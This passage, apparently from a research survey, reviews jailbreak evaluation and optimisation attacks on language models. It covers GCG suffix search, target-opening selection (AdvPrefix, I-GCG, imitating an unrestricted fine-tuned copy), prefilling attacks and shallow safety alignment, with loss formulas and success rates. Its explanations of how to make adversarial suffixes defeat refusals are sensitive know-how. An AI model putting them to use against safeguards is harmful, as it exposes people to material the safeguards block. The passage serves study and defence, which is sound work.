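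Several recent proposals break the judge's decision into smaller parts. JADES, a graded judge, splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. If the request were how to boil an egg, the sub-questions might be how much water to use and how long to boil it. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared JADES with five other judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. On the first set, which includes GCG attacks, JADES agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of responses, StrongREJECT on 89.5% and HarmBench on 88.3%. JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes.

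That first set comes from the same team as JADES, which may have helped JADES, but JADES led on the second set as well. The second set contains no refusals, so it is a harder test of the answers that cause most false positives. On that set, more than a third of the successes that JailbreakBench reported were failures.

Davis and colleagues use a judge that reads only the response and writes down the request that its content would answer. A model then compares this reconstruction with decoys, such as a request about frying an egg, and picks whichever matches the original request, or neither. The graded score is the share of comparisons that the reconstruction wins. A response that only restates the request should fail, because the judge is told to ignore anything the response repeats without answering. The method rarely accepts a failed attack, but it misses many successful ones. On responses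 that substantively fulfilled the request, its average error was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also show how much the results depend on the judging model. They asked three small models whether each response complied, yes or no. For I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, the ASR was 6% with one judging model, 10% with another and 88% with the third. With the reconstruction method it ranged only from 36% to 48%. The attack consulted the judging model and was run separately for each one, so the spread isn't due to scoring alone. But when the same three models scored a fixed set of responses using StrongREJECT's instructions, they gave refusals an average of about 0.3 instead of 0. Souly and colleagues got good results with the stronger GPT-4o-mini, but these evidently don't carry over to every model that follows the same instructions.

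Not every graded metric measures success. OPTIMUS, from Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026), rates the attack prompt rather than the response.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, the most critical audit, used 6,642 human labels on responses to GCG and four other attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges did little better than guessing. For GCG attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one only 64% of the time. This fell to 48% for a variant of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search. A majority vote does not reliably fix the problem, because on some requests nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

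These results look incompatible with the roughly 90% agreement that Mu found because the two studies sampled responses differently. In the audit, people labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. This removed nearly all the easy refusals, so the near-chance accuracy applies to hard cases rather than to a typical batch of responses. But hard cases may make up most of the responses a judge scores for suffix attacks with a low loss. The same filter limits another of the audit's findings, that human-rated harm stayed roughly level as the attacks progressed. A search could have produced more flagged responses over time without making each of them more harmful.

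### Whether the answers are any use

Even a response that a careful judge accepts may be wrong. Checking a harmful answer can require expertise that neither the judge nor the labeller has. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers, including school mathematics. They trained or instructed models to refuse these questions, applied jailbreaks, and compared the accuracy of the jailbroken answers with that of the original model:

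$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

Jailbroken accuracy is measured only on the questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. The jailbreak tax, which is the accuracy lost when a model is jailbroken, reached 92% for PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. Telling the model to ignore its instruction to refuse did not lower accuracy, which shows that the instruction itself had not impaired the model.

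Success rate predicted the tax poorly. On the school mathematics questions, GCG got past refusals about as often as TAP, a relative of PAIR, but TAP's tax was much higher. An ASR that counts any answer as a success would be about the same for both attacks.

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much in larger Llama models as in smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that Anthropic's more capable models lost less accuracy. Across 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark accuracy on average, while the more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Most of these jailbreaks put the question into a cipher, and the stronger models were better at decoding it.

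GCG's tax was close to zero on every Claude model in the study. This makes sense because GCG leaves the request intact and only adds a suffix, but a suffix that had no effect would also have zero tax. If the result holds for suffixes that do work, the empty answers that follow a target opening more likely come from the model's safety training than from a loss of ability.

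## Loss and success recorded side by side

Researchers study how often loss and success diverge in practice by recording an attack's loss together with a judge's verdict on the response. They have done this in several ways, and a link that appears in one kind of record may be missing from another. Suppose the model that declines cooking questions is easily persuaded to explain how to boil an egg but hardly ever explains how to make a soufflé. Attacks on the egg question would tend to end with a low loss and succeed, while those on the soufflé question would end with a high loss and fail. Loss and success would then be correlated across the two questions, even if lowering the loss on the soufflé question did not make attacks on it any more likely to succeed.

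| What researchers compare | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate suffixes from one search | Whether the loss picks out the suffixes that work on one request | The request may be unusual, and many candidates differ by a single token |
| Successive stages of a search | Whether success keeps rising as the loss falls | A stall has several possible causes |
| Finished searches on many requests | Whether attacks with a low final loss succeed more often | Requests and models differ in difficulty |
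| Responses with the target opening prefilled | What happens when the loss is zero | Without a suffix, the prompt differs from that of a real attack |

Prefilling is the only comparison in which the researchers set the loss themselves. The others are observational, so another factor may explain any link between loss and success.

### Early observations

The first records date from 2024 and mostly concern models that are now old. GCG normally returns the suffix with the lowest loss found during its search. To test this choice, *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) plotted the losses of the candidates that GCG tried on Llama-2-7B-Chat for one randomly chosen request, and marked those that worked. Some suffixes with a low loss failed, and many with a higher loss succeeded. Even so, suffixes with a lower loss were more likely to work.

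They then tested all the candidates on 30 requests, not just the one with the lowest loss. The lowest-loss suffix worked on 20% of the requests, while 77% of the requests had at least one candidate that worked.

Much of that gain comes from the number of attempts. Each search produced roughly 192,000 candidate suffixes. In searches where at least one worked, about 12,300 did on average, or 6%. By a rough calculation, a suffix drawn at random would have worked on one or two of the 30 requests, whereas the lowest-loss suffix worked on six. The loss was therefore useful for choosing a suffix, but far from reliable. It was less useful on a second set of 100 requests, more than half of which Liao and Sun had picked because every candidate had already failed on them. The lowest-loss suffix worked on one of these requests, about as many as a random draw would have, although 16 of them had at least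 one suffix that worked.

Testing so many candidates also gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. Liao and Sun counted a response as harmful only if it contained no refusal phrases and a trained classifier flagged it. If these two tests together misclassified one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful, they would still produce about 19 false successes on a request where every attack had failed.

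Liao and Sun traced the low-loss failures to the first token of the target. They checked where each target token ranked among the model's predictions, given the target tokens before it. Almost all ranked at or near the top, but the first ranked much lower, and the model opened with a word such as "Sorry" instead. The overall loss was low only because it was averaged over a long target whose remaining tokens were easy to predict. Giving the first few tokens more weight during the search did not get rid of the problem.

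In these cases the model never produced the target opening. The search had stopped short, but this was not visible in the overall loss. These cases provide no evidence of what the model would have done after "Sure".

When the target is a single token, easy tokens can't mask a hard one in the loss. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) uses random changes instead of gradients to search for suffixes that make "Sure" likely as the first word of the response. It tests suffixes of several lengths on Gemma-7B and reports the average log-probability of "Sure" and the ASR for each length. The two largely moved together, and both were best at 25 tokens and worse for shorter and longer suffixes. Longer suffixes give the search more freedom, but in practice they also made a good suffix harder to find.

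The exception was the 60-token suffix length, which had the lowest ASR but not the lowest log-probability. With suffixes that long, the model often answered an unrelated request, even when it began with "Sure".

This comparison has one point per suffix length, all from a single model. The researchers also put each request into a hand-written template that specified how the model should begin its answer and how it should structure the rest. This probably strengthened the link between loss and success, because a response that began with "Sure" was more likely to continue as the attacker wanted.

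The effect of the template may be large. On Llama-3-8B, the template alone never worked, but combined with the search it succeeded on all 50 requests, as judged by GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues ran GCG on the same model with the standard target and no template, and had a success rate of 12.8%. The two studies used different judges, search methods and selections of requests, so the template may not explain the whole gap. But the rest of the prompt plausibly has a large effect on whether a likely opening leads to a harmful answer.

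### Failures sorted by final loss

Zhu and colleagues also sorted the 800 hand-labelled responses they had used to test judges by the attack's final loss. Attacks with a lower loss drew fewer refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful answers, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. They concluded that lowering the loss did not raise the ASR.

The hand labels make this stronger evidence than most, because an automated judge would have counted many of the empty answers as successes. However, the breakdown pools four models, and pooling alone could produce the pattern. Suppose 100 attacks on one model end with a high loss and produce 90 refusals and 10 successes. Another 100 attacks on a second model end with a low loss and produce 90 empty answers and 10 successes. If we sorted all 200 by loss, a lower loss would seem to turn refusals into empty answers, even though neither model showed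 that relationship on its own. The real data could have this problem, because Llama-2 usually refused outright and Gemma-2 rarely did.

In a separate experiment in the same paper, Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each model with itself. They ran GCG with suffixes of 20 and 40 tokens and report that the longer ones generally reached a lower final loss. The table shows how the outcomes changed with the standard target. The figures are averages over four runs on 50 requests, scored by the researchers' own automated judge.

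| Model | Refusals, 20 → 40 tokens | Incomplete or unfaithful answers | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 72.3% → 49.7% | 14.6% → 24.1% | 13.0% → 26.1% |
| Llama-3 | 45.6% → 37.3% | 41.6% → 46.3% | 12.8% → 16.4% |
| Llama-3.1 | 48.3% → 48.8% | 34.9% → 34.6% | 16.8% → 16.5% |
| Gemma-2 | 4.0% → 5.3% | 84.8% → 85.3% | 11.2% → 9.5% |

On Llama-2, the longer suffixes doubled the success rate. Refusals fell by 22.6 points, and successes rose by more than half that amount. On Llama-3, refusals fell by 8.3 points and successes rose by 3.6. Gemma-2 already had almost no refusals, so lowering the loss could do little. Llama-3.1 is harder to explain, because even its refusals did not fall. The conclusion that a lower loss doesn't help therefore fits Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 well but is wrong for Llama-2.

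The researchers also used GCG to generate the whole prompt instead of adding a suffix to the request. This nearly eliminated refusals on three of the models and reduced them to 16.2% on Llama-3. Compared with the 40-token suffixes, success rose from 26.1% to 42.1% on Llama-2 and from 16.5% to 47.0% on Llama-3.1, but fell slightly to 14.1% on Llama-3 and 7.4% on Gemma-2.

Here too, removing refusals helped on some models but not others. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one between suffix lengths because the prompt no longer contains the request. The request may appear only in the opening words of the model's own response, so the model can more easily go off topic.

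### Searches that keep lowering the loss after success levels off

Another test is to follow a single search and see whether success keeps rising as the loss falls. Xiao (2026), in *TACS*, did this for universal suffixes on Llama-3-8B. With plain GCG, the loss fell steadily, while the ASR stayed low for a long stretch and then rose in irregular bursts. After about step 350 of 500, the loss was still falling but the ASR had largely levelled off. The same happened with GJO, a variant of GCG that loosens the objective.

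Xiao calls the cause "selection-stage reward hacking". *Reward hacking* usually means scoring well on a stand-in measure by exploiting its flaws. Xiao considers GCG's rule of keeping the candidate with the lowest loss short-sighted, because the best candidate for the current step may leave little room for progress in later steps.

The proposed method, also called TACS, generates candidates in the same way as GCG but chooses among them differently. It gives each candidate $a$ the score

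$$E(a) = L_{\text{now}}(a) + \beta\, L_{\text{first}}(a) - \gamma\, \Delta(a)$$

and prefers low values. $L_{\text{now}}$ is the usual loss, $L_{\text{first}}$ is the loss on just the beginning of the target, and $\Delta$ is an estimate, based on gradients, of how much the next step could improve. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of the added terms. A further penalty applies to candidates that this score favours much more than a simpler score without $\Delta$ would.

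| Model attacked | GCG | GJO | TACS without the look-ahead term | TACS without the penalty | TACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.5% | 61.5% | 80.5% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.8% | 64.0% | 67.5% | 74.5% | 77.8% |

The suffixes TACS found on Llama-3-8B also worked better on seven other models, with an average ASR of 50.3%, against 40.4% for GJO and 10.6% for GCG. TACS did not always have the lowest loss during the search, but its ASR rose earlier and kept improving, so the method with the lowest loss was not reliably the most successful in this comparison.

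Xiao's explanation is less certain than the observation. If short-sighted choices were the main problem, removing the look-ahead term should undo most of the improvement. On Llama-3-8B, TACS lost 15.5 points without the term but still beat GCG by 60. Something else in the method must account for most of the gain. One possibility is the extra weight on the beginning of the target, which addresses a weakness Liao and Sun had found. Their own attempt to fix it that way, however, had not worked well.

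The plateau could also be overfitting. The search minimised the loss on 20 requests, while the final success rates come from an evaluation set of 200. If the ASR curves use that larger set, the later steps may have fitted the suffix more closely to the 20 requests without making it work better on other requests. The loss might then still track success on the requests it was computed for. Plotting the ASR on those 20 requests beside the other curves would help to separate the two explanations.

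During the search, TACS computes its score only from the target string's probability and from gradients, without a judge's verdict. Its 96.0% success rate therefore suggests that this probability can guide a search well, provided the search doesn't just take the lowest loss at each step.

The evidence for that figure is thin. The paper is a single-author preprint that compares TACS with only two other methods and gives no error bars. It relies on one automatic judge, HarmBench's classifier. That classifier agreed with Zhu and colleagues' human labels on 84.5% of responses from Llama-3 and tended to count empty answers as successful attacks.

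### The same objective, very different suffixes

Searches that minimise the same kind of loss can produce suffixes of very different strength. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) collected 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each optimised on a single request with an affirmative opening as the target. They tried every suffix on 741 harmful requests and scored the responses with StrongREJECT's fine-tuned classifier. They defined a suffix's *universality* as its success rate across all these requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

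GCG computed the loss for each suffix on one request, and nothing in the objective rewarded success on the other 740, so this spread doesn't show that the loss failed on the request it was computed for. Differences in loss may still explain some of the spread. The 1,200 suffixes came from only 300 searches, so most came from intermediate steps, where the loss is usually higher. The researchers compared universality with the model's internal activity, not with the loss, so we don't know how much of the variation the loss could have predicted.

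*Attention* is the mechanism that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones in the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the suffix, compared with the rest of the prompt, contributed to the information that attention passed to the last of the few formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's response. In one of the later-middle layers, suffixes that contributed more also tended to be more universal (rank correlation 0.55).

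The pattern persisted when the researchers looked only at attacks that the model had refused. Two suffixes can therefore get the same yes-or-no verdict by failing on a request, yet still differ in a way that predicts how they will do on other requests.

### Setting the loss to zero

In each of these records, the search may not have lowered the loss far enough. Prefilling the target opening removes that doubt. When Zhu and colleagues tested this, refusals disappeared but incomplete and unfaithful answers remained common.

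Liao and Sun's explanation can't account for these failures, since no hard first token is left to prevent the opening. A confusing suffix can't be the cause either, since the prompt contains none. The remaining cause is that the model often doesn't continue as the opening suggests. This is the clearest evidence that the standard target is misspecified for the models in that study.

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* found a similar pattern in six recent models. On average, a generic promise to help led to harmful answers to only 19.6% of requests, and a promise that named the request led to harmful answers to 47.1%, even though the attacker could try five versions of each.

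The missing suffix is also a limitation, because an attacker cares about the probability with the suffix in place, and Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the suffix changes it. They prefilled an affirmative opening and added either a GCG suffix or a meaningless one, such as a row of exclamation marks. Even with the opening fixed, most of the GCG suffixes led to a higher success rate than the meaningless suffix. This effect was a by-product, since GCG had searched only for suffixes that make the opening likely.

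To see how it arose, they took about 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked the flow of attention from the suffix to the formatting tokens before the response. Nearly all the attacks then failed. To test whether this was only because the model no longer began with "Sure", the researchers prefilled the opening and blocked the same path. More than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed for most suffixes, so the suffix was influencing the answer beyond its first words.

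They also ran the reverse experiment, pairing failed and successful attacks on the same request and copying the attention output at the formatting tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. This turned the failure into a success in most of the 300 pairs.

These interventions show that suffixes change what follows the opening. Two suffixes that produce the opening equally often can therefore differ in attack success, and the loss can rank suffixes wrongly. On average, the change helps the attacker, so a test that prefills the opening without a suffix will tend to understate what a real attack with the same opening could achieve.

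The wording of the prompt can have an even larger effect. Andriushchenko and colleagues prefilled the target string on several of Anthropic's Claude models from 2023 and 2024, with and without their hand-written template. The loss on that string was zero in every case. With the target string alone and a single attempt, success ranged from 16% on Claude 2.1 to 72% on Claude Instant 1.2, as judged by GPT-4. Adding the template raised success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 36% to 100% but made almost no difference on Claude 2.1.

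Some of these successes were not real. GPT-4 gave full marks to responses, particularly from Claude 2.1, that only repeated the template with its blanks unfilled.

### Shallow alignment and self-correction

Qi and colleagues call alignment *shallow* when it changes mainly the first few tokens. They argue that ordinary training tends to produce shallow alignment because, in one stage, the model imitates responses written by people. People have no natural reason to write a refusal that starts by giving harmful instructions and then stops.

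In another stage, the model generates its own responses and training reinforces the ones that score well. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning, so training has almost no chance to correct how the model would continue after one.

Qi and colleagues saw the same concentration when they removed Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training by fine-tuning it on 100 examples of harmful answers. Initially, the model's loss on these answers was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, and the updates changed its predictions most at those positions. After six updates, the share of harmful responses had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. Most of such a model's resistance to a harmful request is resistance to the opening of the answer, so an attacker can reasonably minimise a loss on the opening. The results for Llama-2 fit this account, since making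 refusals rarer on that model led to more successful attacks.

Gemma-2 behaved differently, giving incomplete and unfaithful answers that Zhu and colleagues describe as *self-correction*. They suggest that developers may have trained newer models to recover after the standard opening. They inferred this from the models' behaviour, as they had no record of the training. A suffix could also have confused the model into answering off topic, but this is less likely because off-topic answers remained common in the prefilling test, which used no suffix.

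Qi and colleagues' prefilling results seem more favourable to the attacker, with harmful continuations rising above 50%. However, they prefilled text from real harmful answers, tested older models, and asked GPT-4 only whether the output was harmful, while Zhu and colleagues also required a complete and faithful answer. The two results are therefore compatible, and the difference between them doesn't measure how much deeper alignment has become.

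A common remedy for shallow alignment is to train on examples that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In the cooking example, the model would learn to continue "Place the egg in cold water" with "I can't help with cooking". Qi and colleagues found that this training often made models more robust to both suffix attacks and prefilling.

*INSEP* (2026) describes a defence that extends this idea by training the model to refuse after compliant openings drawn at random from a pool of 86, which range from formal phrases to headings and numbered lists. The evaluation uses a separate set of openings, so a model can't pass just by memorising the training openings. If developers adopt training like this, switching from "Sure, here is" to another stock phrase will help an attacker less.

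It is unclear how many current models have received such training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes safety alignment in current models as known to be shallow, but cites Qi and colleagues' work from 2024 as support. Its own method has the model assess the conversation and record a decision before it answers. Training changes the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most of all around the decision. The differences fade after that, so the protection still depends on something that happens before the answer.

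Training a model to refuse after a forced opening also has limits. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* shows that harmful continuations can remain among the model's less likely tokens, where an attacker who controls how tokens are chosen can still select them. An attacker who can only change the prompt lacks that control, so their suffix could make "Sure, here is" almost certain and the model could still refuse in the next sentence.

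## Experiments that change the target text

When a model writes "Sure, here is" and then refuses, the problem may be the choice of target string rather than the cross-entropy loss, which can be computed for any string. A search using the same loss could succeed more often with a different opening if the model produces that opening more readily and follows it with a full answer more often. Several research groups have tested this idea since 2024.

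### A different first word

Changing the first word of the target can greatly change the loss. In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) measured how likely Llama-3-8B was to begin its reply to one harmful request with "Here" or with "Sure". The probabilities were about $4 \times 10^{-6}$ and $8 \times 10^{-15}$, making "Here" about 500 million times as likely. As the first token, "Here" adds 12.4 to the loss and "Sure" adds 32.5, so a search for "Sure" has to reduce the loss much further.

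Zhu and colleagues replaced "Sure, here" with "Here" in the Llama-3 targets, kept the rest of each target, and ran GCG again. The new runs ended with a lower loss. The effect on attack success is less clear, because the main text reports higher success rates while the caption to the plotted runs describes the rates as unchanged or slightly higher.

The experiment supports the claim that the standard target is overconstrained on Llama-3. It is weak evidence that lowering the loss makes attacks more successful, because removing an unlikely word from the target lowers the loss even if the suffix is no better. A model that tends to stop after "Sure, here is" may also stop after "Here is".

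### Openings chosen for each model and request

Zhu and colleagues designed AdvPrefix to fix both faults by choosing openings separately for each model and request. The candidates come from "uncensored" models, which other developers have retrained not to refuse. As these models write, the attacked model's probabilities steer the wording towards that model's usual style. The program then discards duplicates and refusals and scores the remaining openings.

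A good opening should lead to complete and faithful answers. To estimate how often it does, the program prefills the opening, samples several continuations and asks a judge about each. The opening should also be easy to elicit, which the program measures by its loss before the search begins. In the notation used earlier, the score of an opening $y$ is

$$\text{score}(y) = w \log \hat{P}(\text{harm} \mid y) + \log p(y \mid x \oplus s_0)$$

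where $\hat{P}$ is the success rate under prefilling, $s_0$ is the starting suffix and $w$ is a weight. With $w = 1$, the score would be the logarithm of an estimated probability, that of the model producing this opening and then a harmful answer. Zhu and colleagues give the prefilling rate far more weight than that. This makes sense because the search can make the opening more likely later, whereas the loss does not reward it for improving what follows.

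The method can also aim for several openings at once. If $\mathcal{Y}$ is the chosen set, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}}(s) = -\log \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} p(y \mid x \oplus s)$$

Suppose the model that declines cooking questions now begins with "Here is a recipe" 30% of the time and with "Here is a simple recipe" 20% of the time. The losses on the separate openings are 1.20 and 1.61, but the combined loss, which uses their summed probability of 50%, is 0.69. No opening in the set can be the beginning of another, or the sum would count some responses twice.

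Zhu and colleagues kept GCG as the search method and changed only the target. The table gives success rates for 40-token suffixes and for prompts generated entirely by GCG.

| Model | Suffix, standard target | Suffix, one selected opening | Suffix, four selected openings | Whole prompt, standard target | Whole prompt, one selected opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 26.1% | 38.6% | 37.5% | 42.1% | 72.6% |
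| Llama-3 | 16.4% | 69.7% | 70.0% | 14.1% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | 16.5% | 53.5% | 61.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% |
| Gemma-2 | 9.5% | 51.0% | 53.3% | 7.4% | 51.2% |

Success rose on every model and more than quadrupled on Llama-3. Using four openings instead of one helped noticeably only on Llama-3.1. The types of failure changed differently on each model. The next table compares them for the standard target and one selected opening, both with 40-token suffixes.

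| Model | Refusals | Incomplete answers | Unfaithful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 49.7% → 53.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 24.1% → 7.9% |
| Llama-3 | 37.3% → 12.1% | 21.8% → 3.0% | 24.5% → 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 48.8% → 13.1% | 17.3% → 3.0% | 17.3% → 30.3% |
| Gemma-2 | 5.3% → 10.4% | 11.6% → 5.2% | 73.7% → 33.3% |

On Llama-3, all three types of failure became rarer, so the new openings were both easier to elicit and more likely to lead to a successful jailbreak. Llama-2 refused about as often as before, and the whole gain in attack success came from fewer unfaithful answers. The gain on Gemma-2 also came from what followed the opening. On Llama-3.1, refusals fell sharply, but unfaithful answers replaced some of them and nearly doubled.

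The choice of target also affected how much a longer suffix helped. Lengthening the suffix from 20 to 40 tokens generally lowered the final loss with either kind of target. With the standard target, this clearly raised success only on Llama-2, but with one selected opening, success rose on all four models, by 8.5 to 15.1 points. This is the paper's best evidence that cross-entropy can guide a search well given a good target, though it is indirect because a longer suffix may do more than lower the loss.

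The same judge helped to select the openings and then scored the attacks, so an opening that exploited the judge's mistakes could have scored well both times. To check for this, Zhu and colleagues also scored the whole-prompt attacks with HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. On Llama-3, success rates across these judges were 14.5% to 38.0% with the standard target and 82.2% to 84.2% with the selected opening. The gain was smaller on Llama-3.1, and was only 5.6 percentage points when scored by JailbreakBench.

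The improvement does not depend on GCG's way of searching. Zhu and colleagues also tested AutoDAN, an attack that writes its prompt from left to right (not the mutation-based attack of the same name described earlier). With a selected opening, its success rate rose from 5.2% to 77.9% on Llama-3 and by between 8.6 and 16.3 points on the other three models. Zhu and colleagues add that none of the jailbroken models gave materially harmful information that was not already on the internet.

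A second team, Xiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), reran AdvPrefix in *Dynamic Target Attack* and got mixed results. On Llama-3, one judge rated AdvPrefix successful on 75% of requests and GCG on 25%. Each attack used its recommended settings, so the two did not necessarily have the same amount of search. In a later version of the paper, which limited both attacks to the same number of steps, GCG did better than AdvPrefix on Llama-3.

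### Targets that describe the answer as harmful

A target can also be harder to reach and still work better. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduced I-GCG, an attack whose target keeps "Sure" and the restated request but inserts a clause in which the model calls its own output harmful. Jia and colleagues argue that the standard opening contains too little information to stop the model from refusing a moment later.

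In a test of this change alone on Llama-2, using 50 requests, success rose from 54% to 82%, but the average search lengthened from 510 steps to 955, close to the limit of 1,000. Total computing time almost doubled. The longer target was more constrained but apparently better specified, and on this model the better specification mattered more. Choosing the target that was quicker to reach would have meant keeping the standard one, despite its lower success rate.

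The complete I-GCG attack succeeded on all 50 requests, in 55 steps on average. Much of that speed comes from changes to the search. I-GCG can replace several tokens in one step, and it starts each search from a suffix that worked on an easier request.

Jia and colleagues kept these search changes and varied the inserted clause. Without any clause, the attack succeeded on 92% of requests. Clauses that described the output as harmful or promised not to refuse raised this to 100%, while two that described it as safe or secure lowered it to 86% and 88%. These differences are only two to four requests out of 50, so they are much weaker evidence about wording than the rise from 54% to 82%. People read the responses that had passed two automated checks, which makes it less likely that empty answers explain the gains.

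### Guiding the model towards the target

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, ask which parts of the standard loss an attack could omit. They compare the loss on the target with the loss on the opening that a jailbroken model gives. Suppose the cooking model, once jailbroken, tends to begin with "To boil an egg". If the loss is 0.5 on that opening and 3.0 on "Sure, here", the difference of 2.5 comes from requiring a particular opening that the attack doesn't need to succeed. Yang and colleagues call this extra requirement the *response pattern constraint*.

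They call the other unnecessary requirement the *token tail constraint*. Once the model has begun to comply, small variations late in the target hardly matter, but the standard loss still penalises a model that writes "Step 1" in bold when the target has it in plain text. Models differ in which format they tend to use.

Their method tells the model in the prompt to begin with the target opening, so that its actual opening matches the target. It then computes the loss on only the first few tokens. It also puts the adversarial text before the request, where they found that a loss on fewer tokens was enough. The method therefore changes the prompt as well as the loss.

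They optimised one universal prompt on 20 requests, then tested it with 200 requests on the model used in the search and on seven others. Success on a model not used in the search is called *transfer*. The table shows the two main changes separately.

| Version of the attack | Llama-3, used in the search | Transfer from Llama-3 | Llama-2, used in the search | Transfer from Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
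| GCG baseline | 31.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% | 20.5% |
| Loss on the first tokens only | 25.8% | 14.1% | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Opening stated in the prompt only | 51.0% | 44.8% | 81.7% | 49.3% |
| Both changes | 85.2% | 50.3% | 77.8% | 49.9% |

Most of the improvement came from stating the opening in the prompt. Shortening the loss did not help by itself, and it added to the gain from stating the opening only when the search used Llama-3. The baseline already targeted "Here is" on that model, so the gain goes beyond the change of first word that Zhu and colleagues tested. The 31.5% figure is very uncertain, however, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points over three runs.

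Transfer rates also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Prompts optimised on Llama-3 succeeded 88.2% of the time on Vicuna and 87.5% on Qwen2, but only 21.0% on Llama-2 and 13.5% on GPT-4. Prompts optimised on Llama-2 succeeded 5.2% of the time on Llama-3. Success was measured with HarmBench's classifier, which sometimes counts empty answers as successes, and a prompt that dictates the opening of the response could well produce more empty answers.

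Thompson and Sklar found that searches with the standard loss often rediscovered the trick of including part of the target in the prompt, which leads the model to repeat it. The loss fell almost to zero, but Llama-2 was especially prone to go back to refusing. Yang and colleagues, however, deliberately put the opening into the prompt and did well on the same model. The results may differ because their instruction is in every candidate from the start, so the search can't lower the loss by adding it and has to find text that weakens the refusal in some other way.

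### Targets from the model's own responses

AdvPrefix chooses its openings before the search, but other openings may become easier to elicit as the suffix changes. Xiu and colleagues therefore choose a new target in every round. Their program samples responses from the model at a setting that makes unusual ones more common, and a judge picks the most harmful. The program cuts this response to a fixed length, uses it as the target for a few steps of cross-entropy optimisation on the suffix, and samples again.

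The early targets need not be harmful. If every sample is a refusal, the program targets the one closest to a harmful answer, since this may lead to a more harmful sample in the next round. In the cooking example, the target might first be a refusal that mentions boiling water, then a vague answer, and only later a usable recipe.

Xiu and colleagues illustrate the advantage with one request. The fixed target had a log-probability of −52.6 before the search and −39.1 after it. A response sampled from the model started at −36.7 and reached −28.0 after a few steps. The comparison would be unfair if the strings differed in length, because each extra token lowers the total. Even −28.0 corresponds to a probability below one in a trillion, so the model would almost never produce that exact text. If a suffix at that stage works, it does so by making the model produce other responses that resemble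 the target. The loss guides the search, but its value is almost no help in predicting how often the attack will succeed.

In the original comparison on Llama-3, the new method succeeded on 92% of AdvBench requests, against 75% for AdvPrefix and 25% for GCG, with GPTFuzzer as the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rates were 98%, 93% and 47%. The ranking did not hold on Qwen2.5, where the new method scored 59% and AdvPrefix 90% under GPT-4, and the two were almost level under GPTFuzzer.

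These figures don't isolate the effect of the target. The program uses a judge to choose targets and to decide whether to stop, which adds information that GCG doesn't use. The loss also includes terms that favour fluent suffixes and discourage words associated with refusal. Xiu and colleagues give GPTFuzzer as their example of a judge for choosing targets, so its scores are less independent than GPT-4's.

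### Imitating a less restricted copy

A target string specifies one token at each position, even where several would do. Thompson and Sklar relax this by having the attacked model imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself. They train the copy on 2,500 harmful examples until it no longer refuses, then have it write the beginning of an answer. The search still forces the first few tokens of this text. After that, it favours prompts that bring the attacked model's probabilities for all possible next tokens close to the copy's.

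If $q$ stands for the copy's probabilities, $p$ for the attacked model's, and $t_1, \dots, t_K$ for the copy's text, the imitation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitate}}(s) = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{v} q(v \mid x, t_{<i}) \log p(v \mid x \oplus s, t_{<i})$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $t_{<i}$ is the text before position $i$. The copy sees only the request, because it will answer without a suffix.

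Suppose that after "Place the egg in", the copy gives "cold" a probability of 0.5, "boiling" 0.3 and "a" 0.2. Target-string cross-entropy would push the attacked model to give one of these words a probability of 1. The imitation loss is lowest when the model matches the copy's probabilities. That minimum is 1.03 rather than zero because the copy spreads its probability over three words, so values of the imitation loss aren't comparable with those of a loss on a fixed string.

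Thompson and Sklar give three reasons for imitating a copy of the model. Imitation reduces the pressure to reproduce exact words, the copy writes text that the model could plausibly write itself, and a full set of probabilities carries more information per example than a single token. Another version of the search matches the copy's internal activity at one layer instead of its output probabilities.

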